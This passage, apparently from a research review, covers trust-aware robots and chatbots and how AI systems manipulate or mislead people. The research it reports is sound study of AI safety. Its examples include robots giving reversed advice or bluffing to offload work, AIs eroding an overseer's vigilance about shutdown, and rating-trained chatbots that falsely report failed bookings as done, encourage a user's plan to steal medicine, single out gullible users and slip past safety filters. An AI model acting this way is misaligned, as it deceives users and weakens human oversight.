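| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Gear is therefore worth wearing when the chance of a threat exceeds about 47%. The robot's advice counts as a success if it matches what the site contains, whether or not the person follows it. Each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β.

The person follows the advice with a probability equal to her mean trust. Otherwise, her behaviour depends on which of two models describes her. Under the *disuse* model, she ignores the robot and uses her own judgement, wearing the gear with a probability equal to the danger in the advance report. Under the *reverse-psychology* model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

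Suppose her trust is 0.25, the scan shows a 90% chance of a threat, and the advance report put it at 80%. The table gives the expected cost at this site.

| Robot's advice | Disuse | Reverse psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Wear the gear | 65.9 | 89.7 |
| Don't wear it | 75.8 | 69.8 |

Good advice gives the robot a lower expected loss under disuse, but bad advice does under reverse psychology, because the person will probably reject the bad advice and put the gear on.

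Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot planned ahead over the whole mission. It gave its best advice if it assumed disuse, but if it assumed reverse psychology, it gave good advice when trust was above about 0.5 and the opposite when trust was lower. Before the last site, it also gave the wrong advice when trust was slightly above 0.5, because failures move trust faster than successes do and it could make the person reliably distrust it more quickly than reliably trust it.

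This robot can control a person's choices better when she distrusts it. Even with the exact chance of a threat at every site, its best advice would match the outcome only about 75% of the time. Because failures count double, trust would settle at 0.60, and she would follow its advice 60% of the time. If the robot always gave the opposite advice, it would be right only 25% of the time and trust would settle at 0.14. She would then do the opposite of what it said, and so take the action the robot is aiming for, 86% of the time.

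### Paying the robot to earn trust

To correct this behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the mission reward:

Rₜ(k) = Rₘ(k) + λ(k) × [1 if the advice at site k was right, otherwise 0].

Here Rₘ is the ordinary mission reward and λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)). The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. In the example above, good advice has a 90% chance of earning the bonus and bad advice has a 10% chance, so at the first site good advice earns about 24 more bonus points on average. That is more than the 20 points the robot would save there by giving bad advice.

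With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most states as long as several sites remained. At the last site, it still gave reversed advice to a distrustful partner, because there were no later sites where her trust would matter.

Guo and colleagues also simulated whole missions in which the robot's assumption about the person could be wrong. The table shows average mission scores for an accurate robot whose partner's trust starts at 0.33. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

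| Robot | Partner does the opposite | Partner uses her own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes reverse psychology, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Assumes reverse psychology, with bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Assumes disuse, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation works if the robot's model of its partner is correct. When she did the opposite of what the robot said, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points. When she ignored the robot, the manipulative robot scored 98 points less than one that assumed she would, and the bonus recovered about half of that difference. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus had almost no effect on the score.

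If the two kinds of partner are equally likely, the expected mission scores for the three robots are about −789, −798 and −795. These scores are so close that they give a designer little reason to choose the manipulative robot, which also leaves its partner with the least trust.

The study is entirely simulated, and its evidence that people use reverse psychology comes from research on how people treat each other. The simulated people cannot notice that a robot has been misleading them. Guo and colleagues warn that such manipulation could eventually lead people to stop using the robot, but a person who always does the opposite of the robot's advice is still using that advice to decide what to do.

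High trust is more valuable to a robot that gives honest advice under the disuse model when the robot assumes that its own scan is more accurate than the person's report. When Guo and colleagues reversed that assumption, low trust became more valuable because the person did better by using her own judgement.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

A working robot can't survey people after every task, so several researchers estimate trust from what people do. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot can try to pick up an object or ask its human supervisor for help, and the supervisor can interrupt any attempt. The researchers modelled the supervisor's trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and used the choices of 33 people to estimate how trust changes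 and how it affects what supervisors do.

Supervisors almost never interrupted the robot on easy objects, even when the model estimated that their trust was low, so the robot can infer almost nothing about their trust when they let it pick one up. On hard objects, they let it continue 94% of the time with high trust and 43% with low trust. If the robot starts with even odds that trust is high, an interruption on a hard object should reduce that probability to about 10%.

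Trust depended on whether the robot succeeded and how hard the task was. When a supervisor's trust was low, success with a hard object restored it 64% of the time, but success with an easy one never did. Supervisors with high trust lost it after 71% of failures with easy objects, compared with 33% of failures with hard ones.

Asking for help with a hard object also seemed to restore trust 13% of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people see a robot that does this as cautious. But the estimate has an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so it is compatible with no effect.

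They used the model to design a robot that asks for help with hard objects unless it estimates at least a 73% probability that trust is high. In a second experiment with 18 people, its median score was 84, against 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. People also reported more trust in it afterwards. The comparison would have been more complete with a robot that always asked for help. That baseline would have been equally natural because they estimated that the robot that ignored trust had an expected score of 1.02 points for attempting a hard object and 1 point for asking for help.

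Calling the hidden state "trust" also needs support, since the model's only data are people's choices. Mangalindan and colleagues compared the model's estimates with the supervisors' own trust ratings and found that the two rose together. They conclude that the hidden state and reported trust are "isomorphic", which is a strong word given that nobody rated their trust below 3 out of 10. Even a good match among supervisors of a grocery robot would not apply to people like the students who avoided the teaching assistants they trusted.

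*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* uses the same method to study what a robot should say after a failed delivery. Sixteen people worked with robots that succeeded 75% of the time and gave one of four kinds of message when they failed. The table shows how often the person's trust was high afterwards.

| Message after a failure | Trust was high before | Trust was low before |
|---|---|---|
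| Denial of any mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

The exact ranking is tentative because there were so few participants. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so the numbers measure trust in a fleet more than in a familiar partner. But the failure was the same in every row, so words can affect trust independently of performance.

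The paper presents the model as a basis for policies that adjust trust in real time. A policy designed only to keep trust high would deny the robot's mistakes when talking to people who trusted it and give long explanations to people who didn't. The transition probabilities don't depend on whether a denial is true. The paper advises against denial when the robot is at fault, but a designer would have to add that rule separately.

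### Managing what people think of the robot

In all these models, the robot changes trust to get a task done. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents should also aim to satisfy people. Its model is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction. One part of the reward is for progress on the task, and the other is for how the person feels about the interaction. In the paper's example, a robot notices that a user's trust is falling and slows down to repair the relationship, even though this delays the task.

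They also draw on research suggesting that people judge outcomes against their expectations. An agent might therefore correct someone's expectations to prevent disappointment, or exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. The second method creates an incentive to lower expectations first. If satisfaction is the value of the result minus the value the person expected, a robot whose work is worth 6 gives someone who expected 7 a satisfaction of -1. If the robot first persuades her to expect 4, the same work gives her a satisfaction of 2.

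Tsoi and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call "influential inseparability". An agent that can influence someone's state of mind for good can use the same means to do harm. They defend modelling this influence by arguing that robots affect how people feel about them anyway, and that a designer can limit the effect only after modelling it. They suggest limiting how fast an agent may change someone's trust and adding terms to the reward that protect the person's autonomy.

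This is a good argument for modelling the person's state of mind, but a weaker one for rewarding the robot for her satisfaction. Chen and colleagues' robot includes trust in its state but is not rewarded for it. The limit on how fast trust may change, like Kanwal and Tran's cap on each step, would miss slow manipulation and could hold back trust that a robot had earned. The evidence for the proposal is still preliminary. Students drove a robot either competently or incompetently, and observers could usually tell which. This shows that a robot's behaviour affects how competent it seems, but it does not test whether an agent can manage someone's satisfaction over months without misleading her.

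### Trust without warmth

Most of these robots gain trust only by doing their jobs well. Chen and colleagues cite a standard account in which trust rests on ability, integrity and benevolence, but model only ability, arguing that machines lack intentions. Guo and colleagues list the same omission as a limitation. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) goes a little further, though it still leaves out trust gained through kindness. It has people and robots form beliefs about each other's intentions as well as their capabilities, and reports better team performance and higher trust.

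For a robot that searches buildings or clears tables, this is a reasonable simplification. It also makes the trust-seeking bonus safe. Guo and colleagues define the bonus as a reward for actions that increase trust, but in their mission the robot can increase trust only by giving correct advice, so the bonus in effect rewards accuracy.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) applies the Beta model to a robot whose priorities can differ from its partner's, and counts advice as a success if it suits the partner's own balance between safety and speed. In an experiment with 24 people, a robot that learned and adopted their priorities raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65. It gained this trust by recommending what they would have done anyway, and they agreed with about 36 of its 40 recommendations, up from 28. People thought they were performing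 better, but their measured performance did not improve significantly, probably because they already had enough information to choose well without the robot's advice.

Adding warmth to the Beta model would further weaken the link between trust and accuracy. Suppose a success adds 1 to α, a failure adds 2 to β, and a friendly manner adds another 1 to α at every interaction, whether or not the advice is right. Trust in a plain assistant that is right half the time settles at 0.33. Trust in an equally accurate friendly one settles at 0.60, which a plain assistant could reach only by being right 75% of the time. If a designer rewarded the assistant for every gain in trust, it could get some of that reward by being friendlier, without giving better advice.

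## Assistance games with a person who can be misled or won over

In an assistance game, the assistant shares the person's reward and gets no extra reward for being trusted. The best-known result about these games is that the assistant will let the person switch it off. This holds only if the person judges well and the two share a goal. Later models drop one assumption or the other.

### Why an assistant would let a person switch it off

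*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that could take an action worth U to a human. Only she knows U. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff always equals hers.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks and the person always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

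In general, the robot's incentive to ask is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she allows an action exactly when U is at least 0, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because her decision then gives the robot information it lacks.

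Deference therefore depends on the robot being unsure what she wants and on her choosing well. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking her, and does worse whenever she makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

They also model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, with π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. One way to add a bond is to suppose that a fond user overrates every action by a fixed amount, b, so that U + b replaces U in the formula. The table gives the average payoffs for the action worth 10 or −10, with invented values of β = 5 and b = 10.

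| | Robot is 60% sure the action is good | Robot is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Ask someone who never errs | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Ask someone who sometimes errs | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Ask someone who sometimes errs and is fond of the robot | 3.9 | 9.1 |

At 60%, the user's fondness lowers the payoff from asking her, because she now lets through half of the bad actions. The robot shares that loss, so it would have a reason not to flatter her. At 95%, the robot does better by bypassing a user who sometimes errs, because she cancels too many good actions. If she is fond of the robot, she cancels fewer of them, so asking her becomes worthwhile. In causal influence diagram terms, the robot can have an instrumental control incentive on her fondness, but it gains from influencing her fondness only when her payoff rises too.

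If a person is so fond of the robot that she allows everything, asking her has the same value as acting without asking, and the robot learns nothing from her approval. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also models the human as deciding by comparing utilities with added noise. Fondness differs from ordinary noise because it always pushes her towards approval.

The off-switch game covers a single decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

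### When each side knows something different

Even a person who always reasons well can lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that works on only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

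| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse code for the old system and approve code for the new one, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user and the assistant share this payoff, so the user benefits when the assistant bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational.

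The assistant could simply tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to her. She has reason to believe it, since it would gain nothing by lying. They also show that partial solutions can backfire, because giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often.

A robot can also be so confident that the person cannot correct it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. For the first shape, her next block can go on the side or on top, but for the second it must go on the side. Suppose she wants the second shape, but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the first. If it assumes that she simply works towards her goal, it will complete the wrong shape whichever move she makes.

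The robot can avoid this error by assuming that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she puts a block on the side, the robot can then infer which shape she wants, because she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the other one. This works only if she and the robot use the same code. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related problem in which the human is still learning which option is best. It shows that treating the human's actions purely as messages can achieve optimal learning, but can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes them by a different rule from the one the human uses.

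### A robot with its own goal

Treating each other's actions as messages helps two parties with a shared goal cooperate, and a person may also need to do this to protect herself when the other party's goal differs from hers. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a game in which a robot and a human each have their own reward function. The robot knows both functions, while the human knows only her own and infers the robot's from its actions.

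Here the rewards can differ and the human is the one who lacks information about the robot's goal, so this is not strictly an assistance game. The human is more like someone who uses a product without knowing exactly what its maker has trained it to maximise.

Losey and Sadigh compare four models of the human that a robot could plan around:

- A human who already knows the robot's objective. The robot then has nothing to gain by misleading her, and the two play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only their own plan.
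- A human who will believe whatever objective the robot chooses to convey. Losey and Sadigh call a robot that assumes this optimistic.
- A rational human, who doesn't know the objective but realises that the robot may be choosing its actions to influence what she believes.
- A trusting human, who doesn't know the objective either, but assumes that the robot acts as it would if she did.

The rational and trusting humans both choose actions u_h to maximise

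E_{θ∼b}[R_h(u_r(θ), u_h)].

Here θ is the robot's objective, b is the human's belief about θ, and u_r(θ) is what she expects a robot with objective θ to do. The two humans differ only in u_r(θ). The rational human accounts for the possibility that the robot is trying to shape b, and the trusting human doesn't.

Trust in this sense is narrower than the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals. A trusting human believes only that the robot's actions aren't meant to influence her. She may still think the robot is lazy or has different goals from hers.

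If the human is trusting, the robot's problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose state includes her belief, b, which the robot can control. In the robot models discussed earlier, trust was mostly a record of the robot's performance, but here the robot can gain by looking less able or less willing than it is.

### Carrying plates

In the paper's main example, a robot and a human set a table in two steps. At each step, only one of them can bring plates, up to a maximum of two. Each gets 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it. Whoever brings n plates in one step loses θn² points, with θ = 0.2 for the robot and θ = 0.25 for the human.

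Carrying one plate in a step is worthwhile if θ is below 1. A second plate adds 3θ to the cost, so it is worthwhile only if θ is below 1/3. The person and the robot would each rather the other did the work. Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does the carrying if θ is below 1/3 for both.

If the human knows the robot's cost, the robot brings two plates at each step. The robot gets 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the human gets 4.

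A robot facing a trusting human brings one plate at the first step and none at the second. The human reasons that a straightforward robot with a cost below 1/3 would have brought two at the first step, so this robot's cost must be higher, and she brings two plates herself. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and she gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Compared with straightforward play by the robot, the robot gains 0.4, the human loses 2, and they bring one fewer plate in total.

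The result also depends on what she believed beforehand. Losey and Sadigh test an open prior, in which every cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely, and a confident prior, in which the cost is very probably low.

| Human | Prior | Robot's plates | Human's plates | Her estimate of the robot's cost | Payoffs (robot, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost | – | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2.4, 4 |
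| Believes anything | – | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | above 1 | 4, 2 |
| Rational | Open | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.57 | 2.8, 2 |
| Rational | Confident | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.22 | 2.4, 4 |
| Trusting | Open | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.67 | 2.8, 2 |
| Trusting | Confident | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.43 | 2.8, 2 |

A rational human who sees a single plate considers which robots would bring just one. A robot with cost θ gets 4 − 8θ if it does all the carrying, and 3 − θ if it brings one plate and she takes over. Bringing one plate is therefore better for any θ above 1/7, so she can infer only that the cost is between 1/7 and 1.

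With the open prior, the average over that range is 4/7, so even though she is rational, she is misled into concluding that the cost is probably high, and she takes over the carrying. With the confident prior, nearly all the probability in that range is close to 1/7, so the most likely explanation for the single plate is a bluff. She would not take over, and the robot, which can predict this, brings all four plates.

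A confident prior doesn't protect the trusting human. She believes a robot with a cost below 1/3 would never bring just one plate, so when she sees one plate, she rules out every cost below 1/3, however likely she thought it was before. Her prior affects only how she weighs the costs from 1/3 to 1. The confident prior lowers her estimate from 0.67 to 0.43, which is still above 1/3.

This result is so stark partly because she does not allow for mistakes. Suppose instead that she is 95% sure the robot's cost is low, and thinks that a low-cost robot brings only one plate 10% of the time, by mistake, while a high-cost robot always does. Seeing one plate then raises her probability of a high cost from 5% to 34%, so she still thinks the robot can probably do the work. A second instance raises it to 84%. A trusting person who allows for mistakes is therefore partly protected by her experience with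 the robot, but a robot that repeats the trick can still overcome this protection.

### How people respond

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a human and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. A robot that accounted for the human's trust first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced her that it didn't want to do the work, and she took over. This lowered the robot's costs and, unlike in the plate example, hers too.

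The simulated human began with a false belief, which is one reason to be careful with this result. She thought the robot put far less weight on avoiding effort than it did, estimating about 0.1 when the true value was about 5. Pulling the table away misled her about what the robot would do, but it also began to correct this error. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who didn't learn from the robot's actions, the same strategy could do worse than a straightforward one, because pulling the table away brought no benefit.

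They then had ten volunteers balance a simulated pole on a cart with help from a virtual robot. In five trials, the robot always helped. In the other five, it began by unbalancing the pole. Participants did significantly more of the work in those trials, though the pole stayed up for less time.

They also misread the robot's goal. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pole upright averaged 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the other, although both robots had that goal. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, not a significant difference).

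The study shows that a robot can get people to do more by misleading them about what it wants. It doesn't show that these people were trusting in the model's sense, since a rational person with an open prior would also be misled. The unbalancing robot followed a simple rule based on the model rather than computing the best plan. Losey and Sadigh suggest using the method in rehabilitation, where patients may do too little if a robot helps too much. A patient might welcome the method, especially if she had agreed to it beforehand.

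More recent experiments with chatbots suggest that many people don't allow for an adviser's hidden purpose until they see whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then answered those five again. The researchers instructed some chatbots always to argue for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

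Participants in these experiments judged arguments, whereas the human in Losey and Sadigh's work draws conclusions from actions. But participants' reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, which is roughly how a trusting human would treat an adviser.

### An overseer whose vigilance can change

An assistant can also benefit if the person overseeing it stops looking for reasons to switch it off. Carey and Everitt (2023) study this possibility with causal influence diagrams in *Human Control*. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot could influence whether she asks it to stop, and might ignore her if she does.

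Their shutdown problem has the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The AI makes a first decision, D₁, such as how to steer the conversation. The human then asks for shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't. The AI's second decision, D₂, is how to respond, which affects whether it shuts down (S = 0). The outcome has utility U for the human, where U = 0 is neutral.

Carey and Everitt call the human vigilant if she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off letting the AI continue:

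E[U | what she knows] < E[U if it shuts down | what she knows] ⇒ H = 0.

She may also ask for shutdown when she doesn't need to, so someone who always asks is vigilant.

An AI's policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient: whenever she asks for shutdown, the AI shuts down.
- It ensures vigilance: she is vigilant with probability 1.
- It is cautious: her expected utility if the AI shuts down is at least 0.

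The third condition is included because an obedient AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Even a vigilant person won't ask it to shut down if that would be a disaster.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable policy always gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than shutdown, she asks for shutdown and the AI shuts down. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. She therefore does at least as well overall as if the AI always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down gives her an expected utility of at least 0.

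*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes this definition as ruling out inappropriate influence on the decision to shut an agent down. Carey and Everitt say that a shutdown-instructable agent could still manipulate a person's mood, preferences or other instructions, as long as it did enough good to make continuing worthwhile, and that it could even manipulate her into being vigilant.

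### Obedience without vigilance

An invented example shows how an obedient chatbot can benefit from a less vigilant user. The chatbot earns 1 point each evening that a user keeps talking past midnight. Talking late is worth 1 to her on half of the evenings and −5 on the other half. If she asks the chatbot to stop, it always does, and both get 0. A vigilant user stops it on every bad evening, so she and the chatbot both average 0.5. If the chatbot still obeys every request but can charm her out of asking on half of the bad evenings, it averages 0.75, while she averages 0.5 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.75.

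One remedy is to ensure the AI loses nothing when she asks it to stop. A method called utility indifference does this by compensating the AI for each shutdown request. Carey and Everitt give an example in which this isn't enough.

In their example, a human is equally likely to want the AI to shut down or keep running. If the AI leaves her alone, she asks for whichever she prefers. If it manipulates her, she may fail to ask for shutdown when she wants it. Manipulating her also earns the AI a bonus, which can be arbitrarily small. Under utility indifference, the AI makes its first decision as if she were certain not to ask for shutdown. It therefore manipulates her to get the bonus, and then obeys whatever she asks. When she wants shutdown but fails to ask, her utility is −4. Her average utility is −1/4, so she would be better off if the AI always shut down.

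A related method, causal indifference, has the AI plan as if its actions could not affect her request. This is a path-specific objective that blocks the path from D₁ to H, and it leads to the same choice in this example. Neither method gives the AI an incentive to make her less vigilant, but she becomes less vigilant as a side effect of something else the AI gains from.

Sharing the human's reward doesn't always protect her either. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an assistant that maximises the human's utility has to find out which of three items she wants. Manipulating her has some benefit, but makes her ask for the wrong item. If the assistant knows how manipulation changes her requests, it can work out what she wants, so it manipulates her and her average utility is above 2/3. If it is wrong about the effect of manipulation, her average utility falls to −2/3. Leaving her alone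 and doing as she asks would have given her 2/3 in either case.

An assistant that adjusts a user's ratings to account for her fondness for it has no reason to avoid making her fond of it. If the adjustment is wrong, the assistant serves her badly.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions for shutdown instructability. They acknowledge that it isn't practical as it stands, because vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function would have much less need for the human's instructions. They suggest approximations, such as having other AI systems debate a plan so that the human knows when to object.

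### What a slowly built bond would add

In Losey and Sadigh's model, a person's history with the robot matters only through what she believes about its objective. A bond could also change how she interprets its actions, so that she stops looking for bluffs and takes what she sees at face value.

Extending the plate example with invented numbers shows this. Suppose the human and robot set the table every evening, the robot's cost can change each time, and the human starts each evening fairly sure that it is low. If the robot bluffs and she takes over, it gets 2.8. If she doesn't, it has to bring two plates at the second step and gets 3 − 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 2. It gets 2.4 by working honestly, so bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance that she believes the bluff is above one half.

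Suppose this chance starts at 20% and rises by 10 percentage points after each honest evening. If they will set the table many times, the robot's best strategy is to be honest for at least the first four evenings and bluff later. The longer it expects the arrangement to last, the longer it may wait, because a higher chance makes every later bluff more valuable. Someone who watched only the first four evenings could not tell this robot from an honest one.

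People's willingness to take an AI at face value may not build up in this way, since it was high from the beginning in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A bond might have more effect on how far reliance falls after the AI makes a mistake, but five short conversations are too few to test this. Jones and colleagues say that people might be much more open to influence from an AI they use often or have become attached to.

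Carey and Everitt's model can include a long history, since D₁ can stand for every decision the AI has made so far. *More Than Irrational* (2025) does this differently, by having the AI track a person's changing cognitive state as part of its own state while it decides when to help. Either model could include a variable for the bond, but adding one is easier than deciding what counts as vigilance once the bond has changed what the person wants.

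In her first week with a companion app, a user wants to stop talking at midnight. By the sixth month, she is fond of it and wants to talk until three. If the app has only made her forget how tired she will be, she has been misled and is no longer vigilant. If it has changed how much she values the conversation compared with sleep, she has been won over, and she is perfectly vigilant by her new utility function but not by her old one. The definition of vigilance doesn't specify which function to use, so we still have to choose whose evaluation counts, the same problem that arose with changing reward functions.

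Requiring vigilance with probability 1 is also too strict to measure a bond's effect. Real users get tired and distracted, so most would fail the test before they had formed any bond. A modeller would need to know how much more often users fail to ask as the bond grows.

Attachment most directly affects caution. Suppose a companion app will leave a user 2 points worse off over the next year, through lost sleep and neglected friends, than a life without it. When she is new to the app, giving it up does her no harm, so if she is vigilant she will. Once she is attached, losing it would cause her 5 points of grief, so she keeps it. She is still vigilant, because keeping it really is the smaller loss, and the app would still shut down if she asked. Only the caution condition fails. But caution is averaged over everything that might happen, so an app could meet the condition even if losing it would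 devastate a few attached users, as long as shutting it down left enough of the others better off than if they had never used it.

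## Chatbots trained on ratings from users they affect

Losey and Sadigh's robot had to predict how a person would interpret its actions before it could mislead her, but a chatbot can learn to influence people without such predictions. If a developer trains it on users' ratings, highly rated replies become more common, whether they helped the users or just won them over. Developers have good reasons to train this way, since users' ratings are free and show what customers like.

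### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users, in four kinds of conversation:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, and badly wants to give in to it.
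- A user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that reveals his opinions.

The model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the new version. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, the training method, needs only these two labels, which are much like a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Each rating reflects the user's state when they read the reply, so the objective is close to real-time reward.

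Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A pharmacist with a lottery habit told the therapy chatbot that she was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy tickets. The chatbot called this a clever plan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through. In another setting, the chatbot left out the risks of what users were considering, and in the last it agreed with extreme political views. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

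The simulated users rewarded this behaviour because of how the researchers set them up. In the advice setting, for instance, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can learn to exploit a weakness in people's ratings through training, but they don't measure how common such weaknesses are.

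### Targeting a small minority

At first, every therapy user rewarded encouragement. The researchers then changed most users to independent people who preferred sound advice. The rest had profiles, which the chatbot could read, describing them as gullible or overdependent on it. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving well with everyone else.

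Invented ratings show why a minority this small is enough.

| | Sound advice | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible user | 5 | 9 |
| Other user | 7 | 2 |

If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot can't identify them, giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 6.96, while giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. If it can identify them, encouraging only those users raises the average to 7.04. A developer watching the average could easily mistake the rise of 0.08 for a small improvement.

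With these ratings, encouraging a particular user raises the chatbot's expected rating once the chance that she is susceptible exceeds 5 in 9. To reach that threshold from a starting chance of 2%, the chatbot needs evidence that is about 61 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The word "gullible" in a user's profile could provide that evidence, but so could an arbitrary trait. In one experiment, the only difference between the profiles was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster with these profiles than with ones that mentioned gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained chatbot is more careful with users described as gullible.

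In another experiment, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later messages. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others. An assistant that remembers months of conversation would have much more evidence about its user.

### Whether anything carried over between turns

In these experiments, a user's overdependence on the chatbot was a fixed trait in the user's profile rather than part of the relationship state, so nothing the chatbot said could make the user more or less dependent.

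The simulated users also had little time to change, because the chatbot replied only once in the therapy and political conversations and twice in the booking and advice conversations. In the advice conversations, a language model estimated after the first reply how likely the user was to take the harmful action, and the simulation used this estimate to decide at random whether she did. It then added her action to the conversation, where it affected her later ratings. In the notation of changing reward functions, her action mainly changes S, the state of the world. The simulation had no variable for her trust in the chatbot, and each conversation began with a new user.

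For this reason, Williams and colleagues say the chatbots learned "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as to her values. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and the chatbots did not become much more harmful than with one or two steps, which the researchers attribute to their training method. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can learn to exploit trust that users already have, but it did not test whether a chatbot would learn to build that trust first.

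### Safeguards that fell short

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the chatbot remained almost as harmful even when these made up as much as 75% of the data. It did score better on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies, even though the error was included in its input and its instructions defined hiding errors from users as deception.

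Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political settings. The filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from borderline ones that passed and still went on to give plainly harmful replies. A chatbot trained on filtered data can therefore behave worse than the examples in that data.

When 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on the public tests. General tests would be expected to miss behaviour that appears only with certain users, because they contain few of the cues that trigger it. To find it, a developer would need to examine the chatbot's replies to users like those in the training data, and outsiders usually don't have that data.

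### Training on "love" reactions

At least one company has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart that people can add to a reply from its Meta AI chatbot. Users add a heart to about one reply in a thousand.

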